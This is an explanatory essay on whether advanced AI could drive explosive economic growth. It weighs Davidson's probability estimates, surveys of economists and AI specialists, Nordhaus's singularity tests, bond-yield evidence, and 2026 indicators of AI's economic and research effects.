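Growth economists have mostly expected economic growth this century to be similar to last century's. The most recent and comprehensive survey Davidson could find in 2021 was one that Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. On average, the experts expected world output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

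### A survey designed for climate models

Climate researchers wanted the survey of long-run growth because future emissions depend on future output. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) describes the survey's design and reports the first eleven responses. Each expert saw growth rates for 1900 to 2000, then estimated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average annual growth in GDP per person, for the world and its main regions. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each set of answers for 2010 to 2100.

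In the early answers, the experts' average forecasts ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. The curve fitted to one expert's answers put almost all the probability between 2% and 2.7%. The combined distribution had a standard deviation of 1.15 points, less than the 1.5 points by which growth had varied from century to century since the year 1000. The experts as a group therefore expected the next 90 years to be more predictable than the past millennium.

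According to Davidson, every expert in the final results was at least 90% sure that average growth would stay below 5%. Each could still have assigned a 9% chance to explosive growth, but he thought this unlikely because normal distributions fitted the answers well and would put the chance far below 1%. However, normal distributions have very thin tails, and the experts gave no information beyond their 90th percentile.

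Asking about a 90-year average is also a poor way to find out whether experts expect growth to explode late in the century. If income per person grew by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the next decade, the average would be only 4.8%, so an expert who expected this could still have answered "below 5%".

Davidson had three reasons to discount the survey. Long-run forecasting wasn't the experts' main field, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it. The survey included twentieth-century data and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about the longer record of acceleration or about AI. And nobody asked the experts about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. These are good reasons not to treat the survey as a rejection of explosive growth, but they don't show that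 the experts would have given it a high probability if asked.

### From "more than 10%" to about 30%

In the main report, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, because he gives more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and more than a one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. This is a lower bound he was prepared to defend. His best guess, given in an appendix, is about 30%. He calls this estimate "not at all robust" and writes that on another day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%.

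The appendix replaces both minimum values with estimates. He set the level of AI required at a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top-quality person could do remotely. He thought such AI would probably lead quickly to the necessary robots. In some growth models, growth takes a few decades to climb to 30% even after robots can replace every worker, so he set a deadline of 2080. He considered this conservative, since he expected the climb to take only years.

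| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A virtual worker exists by 2080 | 45% |
| AI of this kind tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| Explosive growth through AI (the three multiplied) | 27% |
| Explosive growth without such AI (2% of the remaining 55%) | 1% |
| Total | 28%, which he rounds to 30% |

The 80% began as the weight he gave to theories in which new ideas drive growth. He raised it to 90% because several other theories also predict explosive growth if machines replace workers, then lowered it again because all of these models might fail in an economy so unlike today's. The 2% allows for other causes, such as simulated human brains, radical biotechnology or something nobody has thought of.

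Multiplying the probabilities for the second and third steps gives a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives. Davidson says he would have given 75% if he had estimated this directly. Breaking the estimate into steps organizes his judgments but doesn't make them more accurate.

Even with these figures, explosive growth isn't the outcome he thought most likely. He gave about 40% to growth in income per person below 1.5% a year, 25% to growth within its recent range, and 8% to a lasting rise above 5% that falls short of an explosion. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

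### When the AI might arrive

The 45% probability of a virtual worker by 2080 combines three sources. The first is a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The second is Cotra's forecast of when developers will be able to afford enough computation to match biological benchmarks, such as the computing power of the human brain. The third is Davidson's earlier report on "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of human-level AI from the history of other ambitious technologies.

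The last column below applies the rest of his calculation to each source's central estimate:

| Source | Chance by 2080 (low, central, high) | Weight | Chance of explosive growth if this were the only source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% (one figure) | 15% | 28% |
| Cotra's forecast | 40%, 70%, 90% | 70% | 43% |
| Semi-informative priors | 4%, 15%, 30% | 15% | 11% |

Davidson was more cautious than Cotra and used about 50% for her method instead of her central 70%, which makes the weighted average 44%. If the priors are the only evidence on timing, his minimum of 10% only just holds with their central estimate, and their low estimate of 4% would reduce the chance of explosive growth to about 4%.

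Cotra's central forecast was about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson's priors gave about 20% by 2100. Cotra and Davidson define the AI they forecast slightly differently, but that can't explain so large a gap. Davidson still describes Cotra's forecast as broadly consistent with plausible priors, although her low estimate for 2080 is higher than his high estimate.

In "The Most Important Century", Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These figures are somewhat lower than Cotra's and far above the priors. They reflect his judgment about how to combine the same reports and surveys, so they shouldn't count as additional evidence.

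The other estimates were not fully independent either. Cotra guided Davidson's work on explosive growth throughout, and her own forecast drew on their colleague Carlsmith's study of the brain. The methods differ, and the low result from the priors suggests the staff were not simply repeating one another. But the researcher survey, the only one of the three sources from outside the funder, received 15% of the weight.

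It would also be circular to cite the 30% as support for Cotra's forecast. Davidson set out to learn whether economics gave strong reasons to reject that forecast, and then made it the main input to his own probability. The 60% chance of an explosion once the AI exists comes from his work on growth, and someone with different views on timing can keep that figure and replace the 45%.

### Asking economists to assume advanced AI

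Economists did hear about AI in a newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public forecast the American economy. The survey took eight hours on average to complete. Open Philanthropy paid for the research.

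Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions cover what AI can do, and participants had to judge how quickly people would adopt it.

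The economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast average annual GDP growth over two five-year periods, first without assuming any scenario and then for each scenario. The medians were:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
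| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists were fairly optimistic for their profession. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9% to 2.1%. But no group's median forecast was close to 30%. Even if machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth in the late 2040s to be slower than the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

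The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that workers would use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They evidently assumed that firms would take decades to adopt machines that already match people on price and reliability. Davidson's models allow for much faster replacement of workers, which explains much of the difference between his conclusions and theirs.

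### How much the newer survey settles

These results weaken two of Davidson's objections to the 2018 survey. Nearly all of the economists worked on AI, growth or technological change, and they considered AI in detail, yet they still forecast moderate growth. However, only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the participants as "leading economists", but only two came from the group that the researchers had classed as well known. The economists who took part were also younger than those invited, and a larger share were European. Reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference.

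The objection about extreme outcomes still applies. Participants gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, as in the earlier survey, and for some of the analysis the researchers treated any growth above 10% as 10%. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s was 7%, and the median AI specialist's was 9.3%. A typical economist therefore gives about a 10% chance to growth above 7%, even with AI this capable. The survey can't show how much of that chance, if any, they would give to growth of 30%. Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data displayed beside the questions.

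The comparison with Davidson's 60% is also inexact because his figure covers world growth up to 2100, while the survey covers American growth up to 2049. In addition, AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks may leave bottlenecks that AI able to do *every* remote job would remove. The results count against his expectation that growth would explode within years of the AI's arrival, but they are weaker evidence against an explosion several decades later.

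AI specialists and economists still disagree, mainly about the long-run effects of very capable AI. At the specialists' forecast of 5.3% annual growth, output would double in about 13 years, compared with about 20 years at the economists' 3.5%. But opinions differ more within each group than between the two groups, and some experts forecast growth well above 10%.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that such disputes are about the future of AI and hardly about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Nearly 80% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario for AI progress. About 16% came from economists forecasting different growth for the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario was likely. On these figures, economists disagree far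 more about how AI would affect growth than about how fast AI will improve.

The test probably understates disagreement about AI, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit. If one participant expects AI to barely meet the scenario's description and another expects it to go far beyond, the calculation treats the difference between their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The participants' written explanations suggest that most understood the scenarios similarly, though they often assumed slower progress in robotics than the description specified.

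Other surveys produced broadly similar results. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 report on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2047. They also compare their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered similar questions in February 2026. The panel members thought rapid progress was more likely than the main survey's participants did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were almost the same.

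## Signs in current economic data

Before the industrial revolution had much effect on total output, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If AI is about to raise world growth from 3% a year to 30%, there should be similar signs, perhaps in a few industries, in capital's share of income, or in the prices investors pay for long-term bonds.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

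In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus derived seven signs of a singularity from growth theory and looked for them in American data up to about 2014. He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. He published a later version of the paper in an economics journal in 2021.

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but this alone is weak evidence about growth. People need food as well as information, and factories also need labor, energy and materials. Cheaper computing transforms growth only if information can easily substitute for other things, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Either consumers would spend a larger share of their income on information products as these get cheaper, or firms would use computers in place of workers.

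Suppose that, for consumers, computers get 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else and the elasticity is 1.25. Their share of spending rises by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5%, a year. Starting from 2%, it reaches about 2.6% after a decade, which is close to what happened in the United States after 2000. By then, total consumption grows only 0.06 percentage points a year faster, because more of it consists of the fast-improving product.

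For firms, Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, computers that improve by 10% a year and the same elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

The American data gave these results:

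| Sign of an approaching singularity | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | It rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
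| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises toward 100% | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% | Positive, over 100 years away |
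| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Nordhaus got the dates for the two positive results by extending their trends. If capital's share of income kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100. At its slower pace since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, this would take two centuries. Some economists also suspect that much of the increase comes from housing or measurement errors.

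Official statistics may miss much of what computers do for people. Nordhaus concluded that the error was tiny, but his arithmetic in the 2015 version is wrong. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of output. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth for these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would underestimate total productivity growth by 0.25 points, not his 0.025. His assumptions about free internet services also imply a value of about $400 billion a year, not $135 billion, which adds another 0.1 points to the underestimate. Even with both corrections, productivity growth would be nowhere near explosive.

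Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that four of the six results for production had the opposite sign from the one the model predicts. One of the four, the ratio of capital to output, is questionable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which repeats some of the tests, leaves it out because AI could push it either way. The ratio might rise at first if computers accumulate before they raise output much, but it would fall later as each machine produced more. In an economy where machines do everything and output is A·K, the ratio is 1/A, which falls as technology improves.

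### How much warning to expect

Davidson concluded that Nordhaus's results make explosive growth before 2040 less likely but hardly change its probability between 2050 and 2100. He expected economy-wide statistics to give more warning than output itself, but less than statistics on information technology, and much less than figures for machine learning alone. He said he didn't know how many years of warning any of them would give. Nordhaus's data end eight years before the release of ChatGPT, so they mostly describe the effects of ordinary computers.

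In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% on economic evidence alone. But he thought Nordhaus relied on fairly little data from a short period and on a model with very strong assumptions. He gave more weight to the tendency of slow growth to persist, which he thought should delay any explosion by at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's forecast.

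### What interest rates imply

Statistics on output and wages describe the past, whereas the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore proposed using real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to forecast AI. They start from a standard equation:

r = ρ + θ·g

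Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, including the risk that they won't be alive to enjoy it. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

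If θ is 1 and ρ is 1%, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% when expected growth rises from 2% to 30%. In an earlier essay on the same argument, Chow and colleagues report that the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that Britain sold a 50-year bond in 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%. They conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise.

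The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is fairly good. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth, and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries give similar results. The evidence on extinction risk is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. But this concerns individual deaths rather than extinction, and someone who expects only their own death may still save for their children.

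The test is much better at detecting near-certainty of explosive growth than a modest probability of it. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years. With the same values of θ and ρ, the 30-year rate rises only from 3% to about 3.3%. Even a 50% chance raises it only to about 5%. An extra dollar is worth little to people who have become very rich, so the explosive futures add little to what investors will pay for the bond today. Low rates in 2022 were therefore good evidence that investors didn't expect an explosion soon, but rates would have been similar whether investors gave it no chance or a 10% chance.

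Other influences on rates make a small effect even harder to detect. Brookings summarizes research that puts the underlying real rate in advanced economies at 0% to 1.2%, compared with more than 7% in the early 1980s, and attributes the fall partly to aging populations and slow productivity growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, people who expect AI to bring entirely new products, rather than more of the old ones, might save to buy them. Inequality could also weaken the effect if most savers expect to gain nothing. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly leave most people out.

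Economists disagree about whether real interest rates would rise or fall as growth accelerated. Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that they would fall to zero, though this is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

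In the simplest model, the average release either reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or made extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless abundance seem less likely. Taken literally, this growth estimate implies that 30 such releases would have reduced expected growth by 1.5 points, most of the usual 2%, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that allow growth expectations to rise. AI might enrich wealthy people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, who co-wrote *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth.

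*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fall when companies release models they keep to themselves and rise when they release models anyone can download. Investors evidently care about AI, but nobody can yet infer a growth forecast from their reaction.

### The indicators in 2026

World output is still growing by about 3% a year. For the United States, Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. It fits a trend to each series up to 2019, simulates how the series might have developed if it had stayed near its 2010 level, and compares the latest figures with the simulations. A figure above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. The ratings in July 2026 were:

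| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's costs ultimately go to capital |

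If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the twelve would reach at least the mild category by chance, but six did. However, the method counts the continuation of an existing trend as evidence, and both strong ratings are for series that were already rising long before modern AI. Output and productivity, where a growth explosion would have to appear, are growing at about their usual rates.

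The two neutral measures of industry costs are a useful check on Karnofsky's idea of a small group of industries that supply themselves without human labor. They measure the share of spending on a product that pays for capital rather than workers, counting the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines with no human help. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly.

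Changes are clearer in the job market for young people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown even in the most exposed occupations, by 1.1% a year.

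Economists disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. A Danish study found the same age pattern but no connection with whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI, and another study attributes the decline to remote work. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample, so even if AI caused the whole decline, it would still be far from replacing labor in general.

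### Fast growth in a small sector

A few companies are growing much faster than 30% a year. Xinhua (November 2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*

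These figures are small next to a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Nvidia's extra revenue is about $235 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of world output. Its contribution to growth is smaller, because national accounts subtract what a company buys from its suppliers. Adding up the revenue of AI companies also counts some money twice, since developers spend much of their income on computing. And if customers pay for AI by spending less on something else, total output may not rise at all.

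Simply extrapolating recent growth gives absurd results. Nvidia's annual revenue is about 0.4% of world output, and if it kept doubling every year while everything else grew at 3%, it would equal the rest of the world economy in about eight years. Anthropic's quarterly growth has already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to Fortune. Fast progress also doesn't always give a technology a large share of the economy. Computers improved extremely fast for seven decades but made up only 0.5% of the American capital stock in 2012.

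Rapid revenue growth shows that customers want much more AI as it improves and gets cheaper. By Nordhaus's test of consumer spending, this is a sign of acceleration, because the fast-improving product is taking a larger share of spending. However, a new product can easily gain share when it starts close to zero. Davidson notes that many small industries grow quickly for a while without affecting world growth. He thought machine learning might be different because it could eventually automate a large part of mental work, but revenue figures can't show whether it will.

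### Does AI speed up AI research?

The earliest sign might be faster AI progress inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

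If AI did 46% of *all* research work without taking up researchers' time, and they moved to the rest, they could work about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). The actual gain is probably much smaller, because staff presumably hand over the tasks that suit the agents best, someone has to find and correct the failures, and experiments still need time on scarce chips. But with a success rate that doubles in seven months, this estimate could soon be out of date.

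In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

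AI may be contributing a great deal without accelerating progress. In the twentieth century, growth stayed steady while the number of researchers multiplied, because ideas got harder to find, and AI labor could now be offsetting the same difficulty. Predicting whether the software loop will accelerate requires knowing how much software efficiency improves with each doubling of research effort. Davidson's uncertain estimate was 1.25 doublings. OpenAI's task success rate and Google DeepMind's share of code changes don't measure this.
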